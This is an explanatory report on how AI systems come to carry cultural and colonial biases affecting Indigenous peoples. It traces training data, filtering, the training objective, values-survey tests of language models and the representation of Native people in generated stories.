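# Cultural bias and colonial values in AI systems, and whether they can be corrected for Indigenous contexts

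## What does it mean to say an AI system carries cultural or colonial values?

An AI system is culturally biased when its answers or predictions systematically favour the knowledge and standards of some peoples over those of others. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a study with public school educators in Hawaiʻi, includes an example from ChatGPT. In ChatGPT's account of Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi, the islanders welcomed him at first, tensions grew, and his visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. The answer left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the ruling chief, Kalaniʻōpuʻu, and the venereal disease and tuberculosis brought by his crew, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

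Native Hawaiians are one of the world's Indigenous peoples. Indigenous peoples descend from those who lived in a territory before colonisation or before the present state existed, keep distinct institutions, and identify as Indigenous. The United Nations (2026) puts their number at more than 476 million, about 6.2 per cent of the world's population, in thousands of communities. Their languages, laws and histories differ, so applying a finding about Māori or Cree people to anyone else requires new evidence.

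Someone who objects to the Cook answer may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Saying that an AI system carries cultural or colonial values can mean that it makes cultural errors. A cultural error is an output that is false about a people or breaks their protocol, the rules on who may hold, tell or use a piece of knowledge, and when. Someone who knows the facts or the rules can identify an error from a single output.

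It can also mean that the system's default values are skewed. Default values are the value judgements a language model expresses when nothing in the request points to a culture. Value skew is a measured tendency of those judgements to lie closer to some populations' answers than to others'. Establishing it takes a large set of questions that people in many places have also answered, and a way to measure how far the model's answers are from theirs.

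The remaining claim is that people outside the community decided what data to use, what the system was for and what counted as a good answer. The system's outputs can't prove or disprove this, but contracts, consent records and the names of those who took part in the decisions can provide evidence. The claim rests on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their lands and their knowledge. In the United Nations article, this right covers how anyone collects, owns, accesses, interprets and uses such data.

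One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false. A model could reproduce a restricted story word for word, without error, and still breach protocol. A tribe could own and run a system that gets dates wrong. The Cook answer contains no obviously false sentence, but it is flawed in what it omits and in its use of a mournful adverb for one death but not for thousands of others. Critics who call such systems colonial mostly mean skewed values and outside authority, while others blame missing data and too little effort.

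### Collecting the text

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer requests. The text for the first stage comes mostly from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away.

Estimates of how much of the web is in English depend on what is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages on the million most visited sites and accounts for multilingual sites, which its makers think earlier methods handled badly. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built an open training collection from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots and tested the language of every document. *How Does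 "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compiles the recorded language shares in the finished training mixtures of three well-known models.

| What the figure measures | English share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, August 2026 | 49.5% | W3Techs |
| Pages on the million most visited sites, April 2026 | 22% | OBDILCI |
| Common Crawl documents, 2013–2024 | about 40% | Penedo and colleagues |
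| GPT-3 training text | about 92.65% | Nayeem and Rafiei |
| Llama 2 training text | 89.7% | Nayeem and Rafiei |
| Claude 2 training text | nearly 90% | Nayeem and Rafiei |

At most half of the web is in English by these counts, but the three models were trained on text that was about nine-tenths English. The web alone therefore does not account for the imbalance. Builders selected for English, presumably because their customers and tests were in English.

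These models date from 2020 to 2023, and figures for later ones are scarce. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that about 8 per cent of Llama 3's training text was in languages other than English, and that OpenAI has not published the mixture for GPT-4. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates undisclosed mixtures by having models generate text at random and counting the languages, assuming that output resembles training data. The models it tested lean strongly towards English. It also reports that one model family's scores on school mathematics problems fall by about 10 points from English to Russian, even though Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl.

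Better disclosure would not help much here. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an index of what developers reveal about their training data, awards its point for language composition if a developer lists every language that makes up at least 1 per cent of the text. A developer could earn the full point without naming any Indigenous language.

FineWeb2 is a corpus of text in more than 1,000 languages other than English. None of the 80 languages with the most text is native to the Americas, Australia or Polynesia, though Latin is among them, with almost 1.5 million documents. Languages with less text often depend on a few kinds of source. Of 1,868 combinations of language and script, 1,320 draw more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and the Bible accounts for most of that. The sites include collections of scripture in Aboriginal Australian, Torres Strait and Papua New Guinean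 languages. A model trained on such a corpus may learn a language's grammar but almost nothing that its speakers wrote about themselves.

Even these counts may overstate the presence of small languages, because they depend on a program recognising each language. The detector that Common Crawl (2025) uses for its statistics can identify 160 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a preliminary, machine-compiled table from a 2026 crawl, lists Cherokee at 0.0000 per cent of pages, although the detector can identify it. Penedo and colleagues used a detector with about 1,880 labels and asked native speakers to check 2,000 documents in each of three languages. Only 2 per cent of the documents labelled Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, were in Gilaki. An extra cleaning step raised that to 27 per cent.

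Because so little text exists in Indigenous languages, a model has to learn most of what it can about Indigenous peoples from text in English, Spanish and other widely written languages. There is a fair amount of such text. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) sorted 30.9 billion web documents by region and cultural topic and found at least some text for every pairing, though the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. The Caribbean had looked empty in an earlier run, but the gap closed when the researchers put back the English documents they had thinned out.

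It is harder to establish who wrote that text. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections*, from a teaching unit at the University of British Columbia, describes an internet built on a long history of books, surveys and reports that took Indigenous peoples' data without their consent or participation, while material by and for Indigenous people often had a small circulation or never went online. FineWeb-CLaR cannot separate these two kinds of material because its region labels, which cover only 26 per cent of documents, are country codes inferred from web addresses. A Māori author's page and a tourist board's page can both be labelled New Zealand.

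Much Indigenous knowledge was never written down. The Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga, in *AI*, an essay for a series of workshops on Indigenous protocol and artificial intelligence, describes knowledge carried in stories, song, place names, dance, ceremonies and genealogies, and passed down orally. Communities also deliberately keep some knowledge private, as Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University, points out in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*. A program that collects web pages can't distinguish a story nobody has recorded from one its keepers withhold.

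### Filtering and splitting it

Raw web text is full of spam and boilerplate, so builders filter it for "quality", which involves a judgement of worth. One common method is to train a small program, called a classifier, on examples of good and bad text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that choosing the examples is already a value judgement, and notes that many filters take Wikipedia, books and newswire as the standard of good writing. The study applied the kind of filter used for GPT-3 to American high school newspapers, matched to data on the surrounding population. According to the summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the filter was more likely to class text from wealthier, urban and larger schools as high quality.

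Cruder filters also affect what goes into the training data. Google's C4 dataset excludes every page that contains any word on a blocklist, which was originally written to keep a search engine's suggestions clean and includes the word "sex". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the excluded pages and found that pages mentioning marginalised identities were more likely to be removed. When *AboutMe* (2024) ran ten filters over website owners' self-descriptions, removal rates varied by topic and region. More recent filters use a language model to grade text, so an older model's preferences help decide what the next one is trained on. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines 16 filters, including two of this type.

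Some evidence points the other way. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) transferred English classifiers to other languages, kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents, and found that the transfer added no bias. But the test deliberately set aside any preference the English classifier already had, and keeping so few documents magnifies small preferences. If scores follow a bell curve and one community's pages score half a standard deviation below the rest, fewer than 4 per cent of its pages are kept, compared with 10 per cent of the others. This example only illustrates a possible mechanism, since nobody seems to have measured the actual figure for Indigenous writers.

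Builders next split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They choose the tokens based on frequencies in a sample of text, so a common word gets its own token and a rare one is split into pieces. Text in a poorly covered language takes more tokens, so it costs more to process and fills up the limited span a model can read at once sooner, even though splitting words involves no opinion about anyone. Penedo and colleagues chose their tokenizer partly by how compactly it handled nine test languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. They tuned most of their other settings on the same nine.

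### Why the commonest account wins

Training then consists of one exercise, repeated over what are now typically trillions of tokens. The model takes in a stretch of text, the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this sum as small as possible over the whole collection:

loss = Σ −log p(next token | context)

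The token that actually came next adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01 (using natural logarithms). The sum has no term for truth, harm, or who wrote the passage.

Take an event that 100 passages describe after the same opening words. In 98 of them the story goes the way settlers told it, and in two it goes the way the community tells it. Let the model give the settlers' version probability p and the community's version 1 − p. The loss over the 100 passages is

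−98 log p − 2 log(1 − p)

and it is smallest where 98/p = 2/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.98. At that point the loss is about 9.8. A model that gave the two versions equal weight would have a loss of 69.3, so training pushes it away from even-handedness and towards the proportions in the data. Afterwards the model tells the event the settlers' way about 98 times in 100.

The imbalance can easily be worse than that, because operators often set a model to favour its likelier continuations by lowering a number called the temperature. A temperature of one half squares the odds, so 49 to 1 becomes 2,401 to 1. If the operator has the model always take the likeliest token, the community's version never appears.

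This works well for most questions because the most common answer to an ordinary factual question is usually right. It causes problems when most of the writing about an event came from people who knew less about it than others did.

In a real collection, an article that appears on 50 sites counts 50 times unless the builders remove near-duplicates. They usually do, but this takes out only the reposts and leaves in 50 separate retellings of the same account. Also, p depends on the context. A question that mentions Hawaiian historians resembles different passages than a bare question about Cook does, and the account that is rare overall may be the common one among those passages. The model can therefore have learned the minority account without producing it by default.

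Nayeem and Rafiei used American and British English to run something close to a controlled test of how frequency affects prediction. They compiled 1,813 matched pairs of words and spellings and measured the bias towards either variety at each stage of model production. By their broadest measure, American English made up between 72 and 80 per cent of the regional evidence in six training collections. The British form was harder for all ten models to predict in otherwise identical text, even where the two forms had the same number of tokens. British English is not a marginal language, and the study does not cover Indigenous content. Still, if a ratio of roughly three to one affected every model tested, a ratio of thousands to one probably would too.

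### Ratings, rules and tests

A model trained only on this exercise can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Builders therefore train it on sample answers and then, usually, on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. A separate model learns to predict their picks, and the builders adjust the language model until its answers score well. This trains the language model to match the raters' and their instructions' standards for what is polite, balanced or safe. If every rater finds "ended tragically" a natural way to describe Cook's death, the ratings will not teach the model to avoid the phrase.

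Ratings could in principle reduce the biases a model learns from the web, but there is no sign of this for the one bias that Nayeem and Rafiei measured, towards American English. In 21 public datasets for this later training, they found 28.9 million uses of a word or spelling from their pairs, of which 76 per cent were American. In the datasets of preferences, ratings and safety judgements, the share was 81 per cent. Spelling is only a rough indication of where the writers learned to write, and weak evidence of what they value.

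Several developers also write a document describing how a model should behave and train the model to follow it. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. Values are easier to inspect here than anywhere else in the process because they are written in plain words. The open question is mainly about authority, since a company writes the document. General wording also leaves many decisions for later. For example, a rule to be balanced on contested questions does not specify which questions are contested, or whether an attempted kidnapping in 1779 is one of them.

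The last stage is evaluation, when builders test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, and repair the failures they find. Al Ghussin and colleagues reviewed 277 benchmarks about culture and compared them with the web text. Of 266 pairings of region and topic, 56 had text but no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked one for 11 of 14 topics and Central America for 10, and the topics most often missing included values and social context. The sorting into topics was rough (two human annotators agreed only modestly), though the counts held up when the researchers scrambled the labels. A benchmark for a whole country can also miss the peoples inside it, so a model could do well on questions about Guatemala and get nothing right about the Kʼicheʼ.

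### How a predictive system is built

Schools, courts and welfare agencies use a different kind of system, which produces a risk score, the predicted probability that a person will have a given outcome, such as leaving school early. Values are harder to spot in a score than in an essay, where a reader can examine the tone. They enter the score through four decisions.

The builders choose whose past records the model learns from. Training reduces the total error across all these people, so if 30 pupils in 1,000 are Indigenous, the model will mostly fit patterns that hold for the other 970, even where those patterns mislead about the 30.

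Developers choose an outcome to predict, and it is often a proxy, a recorded measure used in place of something that wasn't recorded. Courts want to know who will reoffend, for example, but what they have is records of arrests and convictions. UBC Indigenous Initiatives raises this problem for Canada, where Indigenous people are 5 per cent of the population and 30 per cent of those in federal custody, according to a 2020 count from the Congress of Aboriginal Peoples. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in each of two districts commit an offence, and that police catch 60 of them in the heavily patrolled district and 30 in the other. A model fitted to arrests gives the districts risks of 6 per cent and 3 per cent. Those scores predict arrests accurately, but they make people in the first district look twice as likely to offend when the offending rates are the same.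 If police use the scores to send more patrols to the first district, next year's arrests will seem to confirm them.

Inputs are the facts about each person that the model may use. Leaving out ethnicity does not remove it, because postcode, school and family history carry much of the same information. Other inputs omit important distinctions. For example, an attendance register with a single code for absence records a pupil at a tangihanga, a Māori funeral that often lasts three days, the same way as a pupil who skipped class.

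Finally, somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the school or agency acts. This choice depends on a judgement about harm. Let F be the harm of a false alarm, where a person is flagged as at risk but does not have the predicted outcome, and let M be the harm of a missed case. For a person with score p, acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p is greater than F/(F + M). An agency that thinks a missed dropout is four times as bad as a needless intervention should act above 0.2. Families who are reminded of the removal of children when an official visits may think a needless visit is as bad as a missed case, which puts the threshold at 0.5. With the same data and the same model, a pupil who scores 0.3 would get a visit under the agency's threshold but not under the families'.

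## Whose values do language models express when tested?

Nobody has written down most of a language model's default values, so researchers have to infer them from its answers. They usually give the model a questionnaire that people in many countries have already filled in, and measure how far its answers are from the answers people gave in each country.

The most common questionnaire is the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in waves since 1981. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*).

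### The map and its two axes

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey's results into a map that shows each country as a single point. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include environmental protection, gender equality and tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional values to secular ones. People in countries near the top place less importance on religion, authority and the traditional family, and are more willing to accept divorce, abortion and euthanasia.

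A country's position on the map depends on how its respondents answer ten questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, national pride, political priorities, and the qualities children should learn. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, combines the ten answers into two weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between respondents as possible. The sums preserve 39 per cent of it, so the map leaves out most of the variation in answers to even these ten questions.

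Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, turned the map into what is now the standard test. In the version they updated in 2024, they tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. Each prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey question, or used a variant such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The model had to reply with a score or an option and give no reasons. The researchers converted each reply into a number of standard deviations above or below the average human reply, applied the same weights as for people, and averaged over the variants to get the model's coordinates. Its distance from a country is the length of the straight line between the two points:

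d = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

On the cultural map, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands. Of 107 countries and territories, it was farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and farthest from the group labeled African-Islamic. Their scores for self-expression were similar, but their scores on the vertical axis, which measures secular values, varied between releases with no trend. "Western" here therefore refers more to self-expression than to secular values. Tao and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which are English prompts, unbalanced training text and the values of American developers, but their test cannot separate them.

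Other researchers made similar comparisons in 2023. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, and used it to compare the answers of Anthropic's Claude with those of people in many countries. Liu and colleagues report that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. *Which Humans?*, a study listed in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), collected 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with survey data from 65 nations. GPT-3.5's answers were less similar to those of people in countries whose cultures differed more from that of the United States.

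### Newer and open-weight models

Tao and colleagues tested one company's closed products. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on five open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) from Meta, Google and OpenAI. With no country in the prompt, all five fell in one small region on the self-expression side of the map.

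| Model | Type | Average distance from all countries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | closed | 2.39 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | closed | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | closed | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | closed | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 2.42 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | open-weight | 2.22 |
| Llama 4 | open-weight | 2.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | open-weight | 3.09 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | open-weight | 2.79 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | open-weight | 3.15 |

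Even a model at the centre of the map would be some distance from most countries, so these averages are useful mainly for comparing models. Newer models are no closer to the world as a whole than older ones, and GPT-OSS (120B) is farther from the average country than GPT-3 was.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, four Chinese models and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in its self-expressive half. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 always refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT always refused to answer about national pride. Answers to these questions account for much of the distance between countries on the map, so a model trained to avoid controversy may have no measurable position.

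Liu and colleagues used 144 questions, where the map uses ten, and compared full distributions of answers. Without naming a country, they had each model estimate the percentage of answers each option would get. They then scored the estimates by how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match a real country's. Suppose a country's answers to a four-option question split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the model estimates 20, 30, 30 and 20. Matching the two requires an average move of half a step. The longest possible move is three steps, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

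GPT-5 had the best average score across all countries, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. A high score can mislead because some countries are close to the world average, so Liu and colleagues also scored the average human answer against each country. It matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did, including Chile and especially developing countries such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. The two did about equally well for the United States, and the model did better for some other rich countries. This comparison is probably the cleanest evidence of a skew, because it removes the advantage of countries close to the world average.

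In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) prompted five open-weight models with 234 occupations, such as nurse, teacher and accountant, which is closer to ordinary use than telling a chatbot that it is an average human being. Accounting and cybersecurity jobs moved the answers towards the map's Confucian region, and religious jobs moved them towards tradition, but the answers for most fields of work stayed near Protestant Europe.

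Results for the newest models are harder to find. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it tests how well they place 40 countries on the map rather than which values they express by default. A model can describe Jordanians' views accurately and still give answers typical of Finns when the prompt doesn't mention Jordan.

### Do a model's values follow its builder's country?

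If developers' values explained the skew, Chinese models should lean towards China. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested this with two DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) It used a different questionnaire, by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The 24 questions yield six scores, for traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, each on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Luther and Brown added up the six gaps between a model's scores and a country's, and counted a total of 90 or less as a strong match.

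When the models were asked in English with no country named, DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States was 68.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1's was 76.25. GPT-5 was no closer, at 76.75. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China even when the researchers asked in Chinese and told them to answer as Chinese people. GPT-4, an American model, was the only one closer to China in English, though it matched neither country well, with a distance of 127.75 from China and 191.75 from the United States. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites an earlier study with the same questionnaire that also found GPT-4 closer to China than to the United States, so this result was probably not due to chance.

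The study compares only two countries, so it can show that DeepSeek's answers are nearer to American than to Chinese ones, but not whether a third country's would be nearer still. Luther and Brown also changed "do you feel" to "does the average person feel", which makes a model more likely to describe other people. To imitate the variety of a population, they set the temperature to 2, which brings the frequencies of a model's likely and unlikely answers closer together.

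Other studies have found similar results. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 does not match China especially well, though it handles Chinese well. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked an American, a Polish and a Chinese model how important God is in one's life. Each model had to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education. No model did best on its home population (Slovakia stood in for Poland, which is missing from the latest survey wave), and the Chinese model did worst on Chinese people. This is only weak additional evidence, because the Chinese model was much smaller than the other two and imitating a described person is a different task from answering by default.

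So where a company is based does not determine whose values its model expresses. One explanation is that developers everywhere train on much the same text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 models over 500 possible events and found that larger models had more similar preferences. They suspect that shared training data is the reason. Nguyen and Ahmad are less sure, because three Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text still scored on the self-expressive side. They think the test itself, ten questions in English, may produce much of the pattern. A question in English resembles English passages more than Chinese ones, which would favour answers common in English text. But the language of the questions cannot explain the whole pattern, because DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were also closer to the American ones.

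### How much depends on wording and format

The view a language model gives on abortion often depends on whether the list of options starts with "always" or "never". In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, varied whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. These changes in layout often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

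Khan and colleagues found similar instability in a task that never mentioned values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated the pairs. Asking a model to explain itself before rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. They also tested whether a country's position on one or two of Hofstede's dimensions predicts how it groups with others on all six. The predictions were barely better than chance, for people as well as for models, so a model that resembles Finland on some questions may not resemble it on others.

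Nguyen and Ahmad measured the same problem on the map. For each model and question, they compared the noise in the answers with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) ÷ spread between models

The figure was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), which means the noise was larger than the differences the test is meant to detect. Rewording the prompt changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 attempts. Switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan.

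These results seriously weaken any claim that a particular model is "closest to Finland" or more Western than its rival, but they do less to weaken the claim that models as a group lean West. Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio divides by the spread between models, so models that all gave nearly identical, typically Finnish answers, with a little noise, would fail their test badly. Random error would also scatter models across the map, but they cluster on one side. When a friendly or combative tone moved the models, it pushed them on average further towards self-expression and secular values.

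An error that all models share is a greater threat, because it could produce a cluster by itself. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of such an error. Psychologists often include opposite statements in a questionnaire, so that a consistent person who agrees with one will disagree with the other. The paper describes a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires in which people's ratings of opposite statements were negatively correlated, as expected (−0.69 to −0.82). The models' ratings were positively correlated (0.61 to 0.81), meaning that they tended to rate opposite statements similarly.

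Such a habit could put a model in the wrong place on the map. Someone who picks high numbers on ten-point scales will appear both very tolerant of homosexuality and very devout, which places them far to the right and low down. Nguyen and Ahmad's results put GPT-4o-mini there, at 6.05 on the horizontal axis and −1.72 on the vertical, and it gave homosexuality the top score every time. This evidence is only suggestive, but a country could average a perfect 10 only if everyone in it gave that answer. Some of what looks like Western opinion may be a trained habit that is more uniform than opinion in any Western country.

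Didenko and colleagues tried to avoid the weaknesses of questionnaires by writing 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Across 20 models, changes in topic, role, language and temperature moved scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, which suggests that models differ in some stable way. However, no people have answered the scenarios, so the scores cannot show whether a model's values are close to those of any country. It is also unclear whether stated values predict behaviour. The same review cites a study in which models' stated values correlated only weakly, below 0.3, with their choices in a donation task.

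The evidence indicates that the values language models express generally skew towards self-expression and away from values common in most of Africa, the Middle East and much of Asia. It does not establish the models' exact position or the cause of the skew.

### Whose lives count for more

One much-discussed result seems to contradict even the general direction. Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. From the choices they estimated the utility, or value, that a model attaches to N lives in a given country, using the curve

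U(N) = a ln N + b

with a and b fitted separately for each country. Setting two countries' utilities equal gives an exchange rate between them. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

The logarithm makes such rates look dramatic. If a is 1 for both countries and b differs by 2.3, the exchange rate is about 10, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Doubling the gap to 4.6 raises the rate to about 100.

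This finding is compatible with the Western skew because the exchange rates measure whose lives a model's choices favour, which is separate from whose opinions its answers resemble on the map. A Finn, for example, may well believe that help should go first to people in poorer countries. Poverty does not explain the whole ranking, though, given Japan's place in it. The finding does count against the cruder charge that models with Western opinions must also favour Western people.

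The apparent preference for some countries over others may result from forcing the model to choose. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same countries on a four-point scale that forced a choice and on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. GPT-4o again valued countries unequally on the four-point scale, but chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same tendency across 24 models. When they could answer that two options were equal or that it depended, they did so in 48 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

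This fits the observation by Mazeika and colleagues that a model asked outright may deny any preference between nations. They regard the forced choices as more revealing. Which measure matters depends on how the model is used. In conversation, a model can decline to rank lives, so the neutral answer is a fair guide to what it will do. A task that requires a ranking, such as sorting appeals for aid, may have no neutral option, and the tilt that both studies found under forced choice could affect whose appeal comes first.

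### Peoples inside a national average

New Zealand and Australia were among the countries closest to GPT-4 on Tao's map, each less than one unit away. But the map shows only national averages, and Māori and Aboriginal Australians are minorities in their respective countries, so it provides almost no information about how close GPT-4 is to either group.

Suppose that a people makes up 4 per cent of a country. Eighty per cent of them agree with some statement, say that a river can have rights of its own, and 20 per cent of everyone else does. The national figure is

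0.04 × 80 + 0.96 × 20 = 3.2 + 19.2 = 22.4 per cent.

A model that matches the national average exactly would score full marks on the test, even though it is 2.4 points from the majority and 57.6 points from the people in question.

The national score would be barely lower if a model left out the smaller people's views altogether. A model that had learned only the majority's view would answer 20 per cent, miss the national figure by 2.4 points, and score 0.976 on the scale that Liu and colleagues use, above GPT-5's average of 0.862. A model that answered exactly as the smaller people do would score 0.424. Training models to match national figures would therefore move them away from such a people's views wherever those differ from the majority's.

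Breaking the survey down by ethnicity would be of limited help. In a national sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 4 per cent of the population supplies about 40 respondents. Even if those 40 were a random sample of the group, a result of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. If they came from ten different peoples, each people would have an average of four respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele, who did look below the national level, divided respondents by sex, age and education and dropped every group with fewer than ten people.

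Language narrows the sample further. Liu and colleagues note that the survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language spoken as a first language by at least 15 per cent of a country's population. Most Indigenous languages are well below that threshold, so their speakers must answer in another language or not take part.

The questions also fit some respondents badly. One of the ten asks how proud people are of their nationality, and a Mohawk respondent in Canada might reasonably ask which nation is meant. Another asks how important God is, and someone whose obligations are to ancestors or to a river has no obvious answer. On the map, national pride and religious devotion both count towards the traditional end of the same axis, so a deeply religious person who has no love for the state that colonised their land would be placed somewhere in the middle, as if they were moderate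 on both. None of the ten questions covers duties to land or who may share a people's knowledge.

None of these studies compares a model's answers with those of Indigenous respondents. They measure how much closer a model's answers are to the values of some countries than others, and reducing that gap would not necessarily bring the answers closer to the values of Indigenous peoples within those countries.

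## How do generative systems misrepresent Indigenous peoples in teaching?

Surveys provide little evidence of how language models treat Indigenous peoples, but anyone who knows a people well can judge a lesson about them. Many teachers have to give such lessons. Australia's national curriculum requires them to cover Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures, and as Zhao and colleagues note, public schools in Hawaiʻi have had to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987. Some of these teachers now use chatbots to help. The models seldom include Indigenous people in what they write unless the prompt mentions them, and when it does, they often produce a stereotype with invented details.

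### Missing until named

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories between August and November 2023 from five leading models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Each model answered 100 prompts 1,000 times. The prompts asked for stories about school, work or personal relationships, such as one about "an American student who excels in science class". None of them mentioned race. Half of the prompts paired a more powerful character with a less powerful one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling student, and the other half involved no difference in power.

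Most of the stories gave their characters only a first name, so the researchers used first names to estimate race. They took their probabilities mainly from Florida's voter register, which lists 27 million people with the race they chose for themselves. On the register, 72.3 per cent of people called Maria are Latino, so each Maria in a story counted as 0.723 of a Latino character, and the remainder went to other groups. A group's share of the characters is the average of these fractions:

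share of group = (1/n) × Σ P(group | first name of character)

A group's representation ratio is its share of the characters in the stories divided by its share of the United States population, so a ratio of 1 means that the group appears as often in the stories as in the country. White characters made up between 71 and 84 per cent of all characters, depending on the model and the topic, and their typical ratio was between 1.25 and 1.34. The typical ratio for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders in stories about work was 0.66, the highest for any minority. Almost no first name in the stories had more than a 24 per cent chance of belonging to a Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or more than a 10 per cent chance of belonging to an American Indian or Alaska Native.

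First names are a poor way to measure this. Many Navajo and Cherokee people are called Sarah or John, and the method counts a Navajo character called Sarah as mostly white. American Indians are also a small minority of Florida's voters, which means few common names could reach 10 per cent, whatever the models wrote. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 people with each common name are American Indian. A model that used only common names would score 0.3 per cent whether none or all of its characters were American Indian.

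Florida's register puts Pacific Islanders in one category with Asians, so for the Pacific estimate the researchers used the names of people on Wikipedia, sorted by country. This method may fit Native Hawaiians badly because Hawaiʻi is not a country.

Word searches of the stories give firmer evidence. The names of most Native American and Pacific Islander nations never appeared. A search for "Native American" returned 109 results, about one for every 4,600 stories, and 68 of them referred only to a historical topic that a class was studying. Faye-Marie Vassel, one of the researchers, told the Stanford institute HAI that Native people appeared as objects of study and rarely as learners. Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI's Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024) reports that when a Native student did succeed, a model would add a phrase such as "against all odds".

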